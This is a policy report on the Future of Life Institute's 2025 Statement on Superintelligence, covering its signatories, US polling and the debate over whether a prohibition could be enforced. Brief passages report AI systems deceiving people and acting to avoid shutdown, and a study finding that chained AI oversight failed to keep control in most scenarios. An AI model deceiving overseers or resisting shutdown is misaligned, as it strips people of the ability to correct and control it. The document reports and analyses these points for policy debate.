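# The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence: reception and effect on policy

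## What the Statement says and who signed it

The Statement on Superintelligence calls, in one sentence, for a prohibition on developing AI that would outperform all humans at nearly all mental work. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build such AI safely and the public strongly supports building it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the Statement on 22 October 2025, together with a poll of US adults. FLI is a US non-profit, founded in 2014, that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Its president is Max Tegmark, an AI researcher and professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its executive director is Anthony Aguirre. More than 700 people had signed by the launch, and tens of thousands more signed in the following weeks.

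### The prohibition and its two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place at least until there is "strong public buy-in" as well as "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. The only other text is a short preamble.

The prohibition covers development as well as release, so a company that trained a superintelligent system and kept it for internal use would still violate it. AI below that level would stay legal. The prohibition has no end date but could be lifted if its conditions were met.

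Scientists would have to agree that the system will be safe before anyone builds it, because the Statement's wording is that it "will be done" safely. FLI does not specify which scientists count, how broad the consensus must be, or who would declare that it exists. Public buy-in means strong public support for building superintelligence, but FLI sets no threshold for it, gives no procedure for measuring it, and does not say which country's public has to agree. Critics pointed to these gaps within days.

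The buy-in condition is the more unusual of the two. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote when signing that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement of adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the safety condition but leaves out public buy-in. The prohibition would stay in force if every expert agreed that a superintelligent system would be safe but the public still did not want it.

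The scope of the proposed prohibition depends on what superintelligence means, and FLI has not defined it consistently. The word became common after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which used it for an intellect far beyond human performance in virtually every domain. The Statement's preamble is close to this, describing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, FLI's press release for the launch, set the lower bar of outperforming all humans "at most cognitive tasks". (The press release is now dated 27 March 2026, but it describes the launch as happening "today", and news agencies reported the launch on 22 October 2025.) The organisers gave TIME another definition, a system that can surpass human performance on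 all useful tasks.

A system might beat every specialist at mathematics, programming, law and diagnosis but be unable to learn an unfamiliar job over several months the way a new employee does. It could well count as superintelligence under the press release's test of "most" cognitive tasks, but probably not under the preamble's "essentially all". The press release also drops the word "significantly", so a narrow lead over the best humans would be enough. These differences matter little in a public appeal, but in a statute they would decide which projects are illegal, and the lower bar would prohibit them earlier. The preamble has the better claim to be the definition because it appears above the sentence that people signed.

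### Common knowledge

FLI writes in the preamble that the Statement is meant to "create common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and well-known people oppose rushing to build superintelligence. In philosophy and game theory, where the term comes from, a widespread view becomes common knowledge when people also know that others hold it and know that this is known.

Suppose most members of a parliamentary committee privately think companies should not be building superintelligence, but each expects the others to find the idea ridiculous, so nobody proposes anything. Seeing one another's names on a public list would make raising the subject much less risky, even though no one's opinion had changed. Aguirre told TIME that such beliefs already exist and that what is missing is "people feeling free to state their beliefs out loud".

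*Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025), an Associated Press report, quotes Tegmark on the need to make the pursuit of superintelligence so disreputable that "the U.S. government just steps in". On this theory, who signed the Statement matters more than its wording, and the organisers kept the text minimal to attract a wide range of signatories.

Because the text is minimal, people can sign it for different reasons. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, the world's most-cited AI scientist, wrote in the comment that Hardin printed about what must happen "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which presupposes that humanity may get there. The actor Stephen Fry called it "a frontier too far", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari called it "completely unnecessary". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children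 and serves advertisements, which are harms from existing products that the prohibition would not cover. The signatories demonstrably share an opposition to building superintelligence under present conditions, but they differ on whether anyone should ever build it.

### The two letters of 2023

FLI had made a more specific demand in March 2023, when its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, stressed in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* that the letter did not call for a halt to all AI development. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. None of the major companies paused, as O'Brien recalls, and Musk was quietly founding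 an AI company at the time. The *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, another US non-profit, demanded no particular action. It says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had faulted the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", as Fortune (2023) reported, but he signed this one. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, also signed and top the list of notable names in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, though their companies went on building more capable systems.

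The 2025 Statement falls between these two. FLI reused the Center for AI Safety's phrase about common knowledge almost word for word and kept the text nearly as short, but added a demand for action. Unlike the pause letter, the Statement required companies to stop work already under way only if they were building superintelligence, which many say they are. TIME notes that Altman calls OpenAI a "superintelligence research company", and AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) cites his forecast, made a month before the launch, that superintelligence could arrive within five years.

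### Who signed

The scientists give the list its technical authority. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton share a Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on the neural networks behind current AI. Russell co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Andrew Yao, who also won a Turing Award, works at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted five Nobel laureates at the launch: Hinton, the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, and Beatrice Fihn. That count is slightly generous, because Fihn led the anti-nuclear campaign that won the 2017 Peace Prize but did not win it personally. *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, an FLI newsletter from the weeks after the launch, gives the number of laureates as eight.

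From national security came Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. The religious signatories include Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and two American evangelical leaders, Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore. Moore was also one of Donald Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, a fact that Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* takes as evidence of strong concern on the religious right. (Transformer's publisher receives money from FLI, as the article discloses.)

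Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and the commentator Glenn Beck drew particular notice as signatories from the political right. O'Brien reads their inclusion as an attempt by FLI to reach Trump's movement while Trump's own staff were working to reduce limits on AI. Because the Statement was meant to create common knowledge, their signatures probably helped it more than those of another hundred professors would have. American conservatives already knew that Bengio and Hinton were worried, but would have had less reason to suspect that Bannon was.

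Most of the headlines were about Prince Harry and Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The entertainers who also signed included Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the musicians will.i.am, Grimes and Kate Bush. Other signatories included the business figures Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson, the founder of Virgin Group, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

It is harder to tell which serving legislators signed. O'Brien reports that several British and European parliamentarians did, but doesn't name them. For the United States, FLI claims in its newsletter that seven *former* members of Congress from both parties signed, including the New York Democrat Joe Crowley, but it mentions no current members. It is unclear whether Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, signed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, himself a signatory, lists Beyer among the signatories in *New Statement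 Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025). But in the comment Mowshowitz quotes, Beyer urges policymakers to consider the danger raised by "these leading thinkers", which sounds as if he is endorsing the signatories without being one of them. The comment is therefore only weak evidence that he signed, though it does indicate that he supported the warning.

### The laboratories

At the launch, TIME identified one current OpenAI employee among the signatories, Leo Gao, a member of its technical staff. A later count by company from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), reports six current staff members at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, none of them in corporate leadership. It reports none at Meta, Musk's company xAI, or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. FLI grades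 these seven companies and the Chinese developer Z.ai in its AI Safety Index, a scorecard of safety practices described in its *Wrapping up 2025* (2025). Of the eight, only Z.ai had a signatory from its corporate leadership, its chief executive, Peng Zhang.

FLI's newsletter differs slightly from this count, since it mentions researchers from Meta among the signatories. The newsletter may include former employees, whom the count by company leaves out, but FLI does not address the difference. Either way, fifteen people at three companies with thousands of employees are too few to be a movement inside the industry, although it takes some courage to publicly support a ban on an employer's stated goal.

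Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the extinction statement in 2023, but they did not sign this one. Tegmark told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executives of all the major US developers without expecting them to sign, because they are "so stuck in this race to the bottom". They had apparently not changed their minds by 2026, when the forum post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* urged them to sign, noting that Musk, Hassabis and Amodei had each spoken of wanting to slow down or wishing for more time. One reader suggested that they were reluctant because an executive who calls for a collective halt and keeps building in the meantime looks like a hypocrite, even if the position is coherent. The reader thought a text with an explicit clause that nobody need stop alone might do better.

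Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports on "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement signed by Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and more than a thousand other laboratory employees. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development if that became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The difference in numbers, fifteen against more than 1,200, suggests that many people in the laboratories share some of the worry behind the Statement but do not support its remedy. The comparison is imperfect because nine months had passed and an OpenAI security incident had just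 alarmed the industry.

### How many signed

The early counts are consistent. AFP and TIME both reported more than 700 signatories on 22 October 2025, nearly all of whom FLI must have recruited before the launch. By that evening, FLI claimed over 15,000. Mowshowitz gave 32,214 in an essay that another blog had reposted by 27 October. Soon afterwards, the Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 in its newsletter. FLI then reported "almost 65,000" in its own newsletter, which the headline rounded up to "over" 65,000.

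Later counts conflict. A July 2026 copy of the Statement's website shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, but a June 2026 copy of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) list of open letters shows 134,015. If the earlier figure of almost 65,000 did not include Ekō's petition, the website's count implies that fewer than 2,000 more people signed through FLI over most of a year, and that the Statement gathered nearly all its support in the first few weeks.

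Growth cannot explain the gap, because the larger number is the older one, and Ekō's 5,000 cannot explain it either. One of the counters might include submissions that FLI had not yet checked, but FLI says that every signature it publishes goes through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of staff. FLI does not explain the discrepancy on either page. The list of letters also dates the Statement to 22 September 2025, a month too early, which is some reason to prefer the lower figure from the Statement's own site.

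## What the polls show about public support

A poll of US adults that FLI released with the Statement found that about two-thirds did not want anyone to build superintelligence yet. Tegmark went further than the data support when he said in Hardin's press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Other organisations have since found similar or larger majorities for waiting until AI is safe, but much less support for a ban when respondents could choose strict regulation instead.

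### The poll released with the Statement

The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The full results, in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), have a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", the pollster's term for systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is very close to the definition in the Statement's preamble. The description added that Meta and OpenAI had said they intended to build such systems, and that many researchers thought these could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. One sentence presented both sides of the controversy, citing "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". Respondents also rated six possible benefits and six risks as reasons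 for or against development.

The main question was how companies should develop superhuman AI, if at all. Respondents could answer that nobody should ever develop it, that developers should go ahead only after confirming that they can control it and make it safe, that development should follow normal business processes, or that it should happen as quickly as possible. Bryson Gillette classed the 64% who gave either of the first two answers as "not bought in" to continued development under current conditions, the 16% who gave either of the last two as "bought in", and another 16% as "ambiguous".

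FLI's press release presents that 64% as the share who want to wait for scientific agreement on safety. But 30% of respondents said superintelligence should never be built, so only about 34% chose to wait. FLI can reasonably combine the two groups, since both oppose building superintelligence now and the Statement sets no date for lifting the prohibition. Still, almost half of the 64% chose a stricter position than the Statement's.

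The 73% for robust regulation comes from another part of the survey, where respondents said whether they supported or opposed each of several approaches. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 12% opposed strong regulation. An "immediate pause" until developers prove the technology safe had 64% support, which matches the earlier 64% but comes from a different question. Many respondents must have supported both regulated development and a pause. In every subgroup that Bryson Gillette lists, some form of regulation was more popular than the pause.

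FLI believed its poll was the first large public survey of US attitudes to developing such systems, but an earlier survey, described in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, had also asked Americans about superintelligence. The median respondent in that survey expected superintelligence within five years. In FLI's poll, 49% expected it that soon.

### Where the 95% comes from

FLI reports that only 5% of respondents wanted companies to develop advanced AI "as quickly as possible". Tegmark's 95% appears to be everyone else. On superhuman AI, that 95% would consist of the 30% who said it should never be developed, the 34% who wanted confirmation of safety first, the 16% in the ambiguous group, about 11% who favoured normal business processes, and about 4% who fall outside all of Bryson Gillette's groups. The last three, roughly a third of the 95%, had not said that they opposed building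 superintelligence now.

The 11% who favor developing AI through normal business processes are the hardest group to count as agreeing with Tegmark, because companies already develop AI that way and the race he objects to is between those companies. FLI calls the 5% the only supporters of "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", but its own pollster counted 16% as supporting development under current conditions.

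Other answers in the survey also suggest that 5% is too low. When Bryson Gillette asked about each approach separately, 39% of the people who knew least about AI's current abilities supported "unrestricted development." That group made up 15% of the sample, so its supporters of unrestricted development alone were about 6% of all respondents. Among people who work in AI, support was 52%.

A Fox News poll in December 2025 asked registered voters to choose between rapid AI development, to stay ahead of countries like China, and a careful approach. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 2 in 10 preferred rapid development and 8 in 10 preferred the careful approach. The question was about AI in general and allowed no middle position, so the result doesn't refute the 5%, but it does suggest that the number depends heavily on which alternatives to "fast" a poll offers.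 Tegmark's claim is true if wanting a race means picking the fastest option on FLI's list, but the 64% is much better evidence for the Statement.

### How the alternatives change the answer

An organisation that commissions a poll usually has a say in the wording, which can change the result a lot even when everyone is honest. Few people will object to waiting until a technology is safe if the question mentions no downside to waiting. Agree-or-disagree questions can also skew results, because some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read. FLI's October poll was better, since it offered graded answers and described benefits as well as risks. Two-thirds of respondents thought that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. However, FLI also asked respondents to consider human extinction, and doing so just before choosing a policy is likely to make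 people more cautious.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) used the agree-or-disagree format in a second survey, which polled 1,004 likely voters in February 2026. One item in FLI's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) closely follows the Statement and includes both of its conditions.

Other pollsters asked about stopping or banning AI later that year. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June and published every question in *AI Toplines* (2026). In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll gave adults four options for the pace of AI development in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

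| Poll (2026) | What respondents considered | Support for stopping or banning |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, February | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and strong public support (agree or disagree) | 69% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they control it (agree or disagree) | 82% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% |
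| AI Policy Institute, June | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory guardrails | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, or one of three other options | 30% |
| Data for Progress, September | Pause advanced AI until rules exist, and ban superintelligence | More than two-thirds |

The AI Policy Institute's two questions about a ban are the most informative, because the same people answered both and the ban was the same. Support fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to guardrails, which 66% preferred. At least two-thirds of those who had chosen the ban must therefore have dropped it. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". It also reports a smaller drop in support for a ban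 on local data centres, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative was a data centre with guardrails.

The 21% figure does not measure voters' support for the Statement, because the ban in this survey covered every system more powerful than those in existence, including the next ordinary model. The guardrails option was presented as a way to stop AI "from evading human control", which is much of the purpose of a ban, and respondents had no reason to doubt that it would work. A respondent who wanted both guardrails for ordinary AI and a prohibition on superintelligence could choose only one.

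In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 47% wanted companies to slow AI development and 30% wanted them to stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on another September 2026 poll, describes the same preference for slowing development rather than stopping it. Neither question was specifically about superintelligence. The Data for Progress question was, but it combined a ban with a pause and a new federal regulator, so it is impossible to tell which part people supported.

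Most Americans seem to accept the Statement's principle when pollsters ask about it in isolation. Many of them would probably settle for strict regulation if they believed it would keep AI under control.

### Surveys about pace and danger

Pollsters have more often asked whether AI is moving too fast or might be dangerous. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults held that view in late September 2026, while a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. The poll, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, has a stronger method than most of the others here because it drew its 2,140 respondents from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling, whereas the AI Policy Institute used panels that people join by choice.

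The match with FLI's 64% is a coincidence. A person can think that AI is developing too fast and want better regulation, or more time to adjust, without wanting to prohibit anything. The Statement did not obviously change the share of people who think AI is developing too fast during 2026. Seven months before the AP-NORC poll, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63%, with 16% unsure. A May poll that YouGov (2026) cites found 71%, but question wording can easily produce differences of this size between pollsters.

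A Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. A prohibition on superintelligence would do little about the misuse of existing systems. On a question in the same survey that did mention a tradeoff, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed.

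Polls also find more negative than positive views of AI in general. In the same Quinnipiac University Poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected the opposite. The AI Policy Institute found that 56% of likely voters were more concerned than excited about AI and 18% were more excited than concerned. In a March 2025 YouGov poll cited by the Future of Life Institute, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 29% expected a positive one. The pollsters asked in different ways, so this unease is unlikely to result from one pollster's wording, but these polls measure only attitudes to AI as a whole.

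The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In a separate poll that month, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. These polls show no sign that conservative signatories such as Bannon changed opinion on the right. The signatories may still have made it easier for worried conservatives to speak up, which was FLI's stated aim.

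### Public buy-in and votes

Bryson Gillette's figure of 16% "bought in" is the closest to a direct measure of public buy-in. By any reasonable threshold, it falls short of the Statement's second condition, strong public buy-in, at least for the United States in October 2025. These surveys don't establish whether other countries meet that condition.

FLI's poll allows a rough guess at how much public support there would be if scientists agreed that a superintelligent system would be safe. If everyone who wanted confirmation of safety then accepted development, they and the 16% who already accept it would make up about half the public. Adding the whole ambiguous group would bring the total to about two-thirds, with 30% still opposed. FLI has not said whether that would count as "strong" buy-in. The estimate is generous, because people who would allow development once it is safe may still not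 want it.

Better-informed respondents were more cautious. Among people who scored highest on Bryson Gillette's test of what AI can already do, 72% were not in favor of superhuman AI, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. This is some evidence that opposition does not come from ignorance. However, respondents scored higher if they knew that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, which is itself a reason to worry.

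It is less clear how much these views affect votes. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), compiled by the advocacy group Public Citizen, includes a survey in which voters of both parties overwhelmingly favoured candidates who support AI regulation. Because the question named only AI, the survey does not show whether the issue would outweigh the cost of living or immigration. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, which does not show how important it is to their own vote.

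*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Respondents rated protecting workers about as important as human control, and data centres had become prominent in major races before the midterm elections. So a candidate who gains votes by being tough on AI may be gaining them because of concerns about jobs or a local data centre. Voters who care about superintelligence also have no obvious party to support. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither to do a good job.

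## The dispute over whether the prohibition could work

Public support for the prohibition does not show that a government could write it into law or enforce it, and Dean Ball doubted both. Ball is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, and helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser. Soon after the launch he called the Statement counterproductive and silly, argued with its defenders on X, and offered to discuss it live with Tegmark. They did so in November 2025 on the podcast Doom Debates, and its host, Liron Shapira, published the transcript as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

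### Defining what would be illegal

Ball argued that a ban would need a statute defining superintelligence, and that any workable definition would also outlaw systems people want. He imagined an AI that had solved all the outstanding problems in mathematics, compressed a century of progress in some sciences into five or ten years, become better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning, and was speeding up AI research. Ball expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would pose the dangers that worry Tegmark. He thought legislators would in practice allow the next generation of models and ban the one after it because it seemed too scary.

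Attempts to write the prohibition out in full have been much broader than the Statement, as Ball predicted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) describes what the Statement's prohibition could look like as a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models but could not train another on that scale.

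They deliberately set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system. A draft treaty quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) deals with the same uncertainty by prohibiting activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence. In a comment on Mowshowitz's post about the Statement, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, one signatory wanted the ban to include human-level AI, since a developer could turn that into superintelligence by adding hardware to run it faster or in many copies. If they are right, a narrow ban would not work. That supports Ball's claim about what a statute would prohibit, but not his view that the drawbacks are too great.

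### Licensing as an alternative

Tegmark replied that the law does not have to define superintelligence. Drug regulators require a manufacturer to measure a medicine's side effects and persuade independent experts that the benefits are greater, without listing every birth defect the medicine must not cause. A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor has to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years, and may use any design that achieves this. An AI developer would likewise have to show that its system would not teach terrorists to make biological weapons and, if the system was very powerful, that people could keep it under control.

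(Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that he said had maimed more than 100,000 American babies. In fact the US regulator never approved it for that use, and most of the victims were born in other countries. The true story is a better argument for licensing than the one he told.)

In Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a fuller transcript of the same debate, Tegmark proposed sorting AI systems into four classes by risk. Translation software would face very easy requirements. Superintelligence would be in the top class, and he thought no company could yet make a convincing safety case for it. He would be content to wait 20 years for one.

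Ball said this was a licensing regime, not a ban, and Tegmark accepted the description. For superintelligence the immediate effect might be much the same, since nobody would get a licence. But the Statement would prohibit development, whereas Tegmark said he would be happy to start with one light rule on launches. Before launching a system, a company would have to make a good quantitative case that it will not overthrow the US government. That rule would not cover a system kept for internal use. A regulator could also grant a licence on the advice of a few experts, without broad scientific consensus, and Tegmark's scheme does not require public buy-in. Russell's remark in Hardin's press release, that the Statement is "not a ban" in the usual sense, fits Tegmark's licensing regime better than the sentence Russell signed. Ball noted in closing that Tegmark had spent little time defending that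 sentence.

Ball expected licensing to go wrong too. Aviation regulators check that turbines and many other parts meet technical standards, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. Ball could not see what the equivalent checks would be for a system that can do almost anything. He also expected industries and workers threatened by AI to use the regulator against it. He would not support a law that made the Supreme Court vote in public on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he would not worry about the results. He thought a panel that included union representatives and considered job losses, however, might block a model that was good for the country. Tegmark agreed that licensing could get very political and that deciding which standards to include was the harder question.

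The comparison with reactors is also weak because engineers estimate the risk of a meltdown partly from records of how often pumps and valves fail, and nobody has such records for superintelligence. Tegmark and three graduate students tried to calculate the risk for one popular proposal, in which people use a chain of AI systems to supervise ever more capable ones. In their most optimistic scenario, control failed 92% of the time. A failure rate that high is a good reason to refuse a licence, but it is hard to imagine a calculation of this kind being reliable enough to justify granting one.

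### Safety research and the danger of a monopoly

Ball argued that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculating about it. Researchers would have to build at least large parts of it and test them in a constrained setting. Under a ban, he argued, only a specially authorised group could do this, which would give it a monopoly on the technology, perhaps as a "global governmental cartel". His nightmare scenario is a tyranny in which the few people who control AI run the state, with a protected middle class below them and a large underclass with little power over their own lives. He said that licensing would make this substantially more likely.

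*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* summarises the replies Ball received on X. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, questioned whether a prohibition would have to take the form Ball described, and asked why even that version would be worse than doing nothing. A commenter whom Mowshowitz calls only Simeon pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power, and claimed that developers can prove a system safe before building it. Mowshowitz also disagreed with Ball, but he did not believe anyone could prove a superintelligence safe. He thought developers could at best reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

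Tegmark's comparison with dangerous biology suggests another answer. Scientists who study lethal viruses need special facilities and prior approval, but no single organisation controls the field. A government could similarly license several laboratories to study parts of advanced AI systems. That would weaken the monopoly, though each additional laboratory would be another place where an experiment could go wrong.

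Scher and colleagues come close to conceding Ball's point about research. They suggest keeping the restrictions until alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, has succeeded for years. But they also expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced capability levels, which their agreement would prevent anyone from reaching. One of their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions is a globally monitored AI project, which resembles the sanctioned group that Ball fears.

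They respond that the present course concentrates power even more. They estimate that if a private company builds a superintelligence it can control, perhaps one to ten people would command the most powerful technology in the world. *The perpetual technological cage*, a forum post, similarly argues that the first country to build superintelligence would stop the rest from following, much as the nuclear powers did with non-proliferation treaties. A race could end less badly if several developers reached the same point together, but nobody can count on that. Ball identified a serious problem with the prohibition, but did not show that it would concentrate power more than a race would.

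### China and enforcement across borders

Ball thought the United States would lose a great deal by slowing down while other countries did not, and he doubted that governments would agree on a joint ban. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* puts this more strongly, predicting that research would move to less regulated places and that a Western ban would give China a monopoly. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a law paper that cites the Statement, warns that prohibition alone seldom stops a technology from spreading and may drive it underground or offshore.

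Tegmark answered that there are two races with China. One is for economic, technological and military dominance, in which a country does best by building powerful tools it can control. The other is to be first to build a superintelligence that nobody can control, which he called a "suicide race". He was confident that the Chinese Communist Party would not let a company build something that might overthrow it. As evidence, he repeated Elon Musk's account of warning senior Chinese officials of this in 2023, when Musk said many of them had looked glum. Tegmark said China introduced its first AI regulations within about a month. The story is second-hand, and China had already been regulating recommendation algorithms since 2022.

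In *AI 140 trying to hold the line*, Mowshowitz gives better evidence that the Chinese government is willing to hold its companies back. China already restricts AI far more than anything under serious discussion in the United States would, and it requires tests before release, largely to check that models obey its censorship. The government might behave differently towards a state project that it believed it could control, and Tegmark's argument does not cover that case.

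Some supporters of the Statement accept that one country could not make the prohibition work alone. Nathan Labenz, who signed it and hosts the podcast Cognitive Revolution, admits that a unilateral ban would carry competitive risks. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the US halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even a joint US-Chinese halt would probably gain only a couple of years unless the two countries enforced it on everyone else. The Statement does not specify which governments should impose the prohibition.

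The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues relies on the fact that training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. A coalition led by the United States and China would find existing chips, track new ones, and prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Members would respond to violations with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and could take stronger measures if those failed.

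Limits on chips would not be enough for long. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level at which monitoring starts. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on AI algorithms, and inspectors would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do that research. These measures are a serious answer to the enforcement problem, but they would also give governments the kind of power that Ball worries about. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement creates some openings for authoritarian abuse and that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

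Self-interest might give governments the will to impose a prohibition. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice facing states and finds that a moratorium becomes a country's best strategy once the harm from losing control of AI is large enough relative to the other stakes. The paper also argues that the perceived harm is growing, and cites the two open letters of 2023 as part of its evidence. If the model is right, a statement that convinces leaders of the danger could help bring about a moratorium even if it includes no plan to enforce one. But leaders who believe their own scientists can keep control would still have a reason to race.

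### Conditions that may never be met

The Future of Life Institute did not say who would decide whether either of the Statement's conditions had been met. A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology had ever met both, and suspected they were an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. The reader has a point about timing, because people often come to accept a technology by using it, whereas the Statement requires strong support for superintelligence before it exists.

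Scher and colleagues suggest more specific conditions for ending the halt, including progress in alignment, an established consensus that the methods work, a monitored project, and strong controls on misuse. World leaders could also insist on solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. Each extra condition would make the halt harder to end, and Scher and colleagues already say it might last for decades.

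A broad scientific consensus on safety looks distant. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that outperforms humans at every task. Public buy-in could take even longer, because three in ten Americans polled for FLI said nobody should ever build superintelligence.

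The prohibition would not have to be permanent. A legislature that passed it could repeal it whether or not the conditions had been met, and a statute would presumably name someone to decide whether they had. An endless ban is more likely under a treaty, which one country cannot rewrite alone. It is also more likely if "broad" scientific consensus came to mean near unanimity, because a small minority of scientists could then block superintelligence indefinitely.

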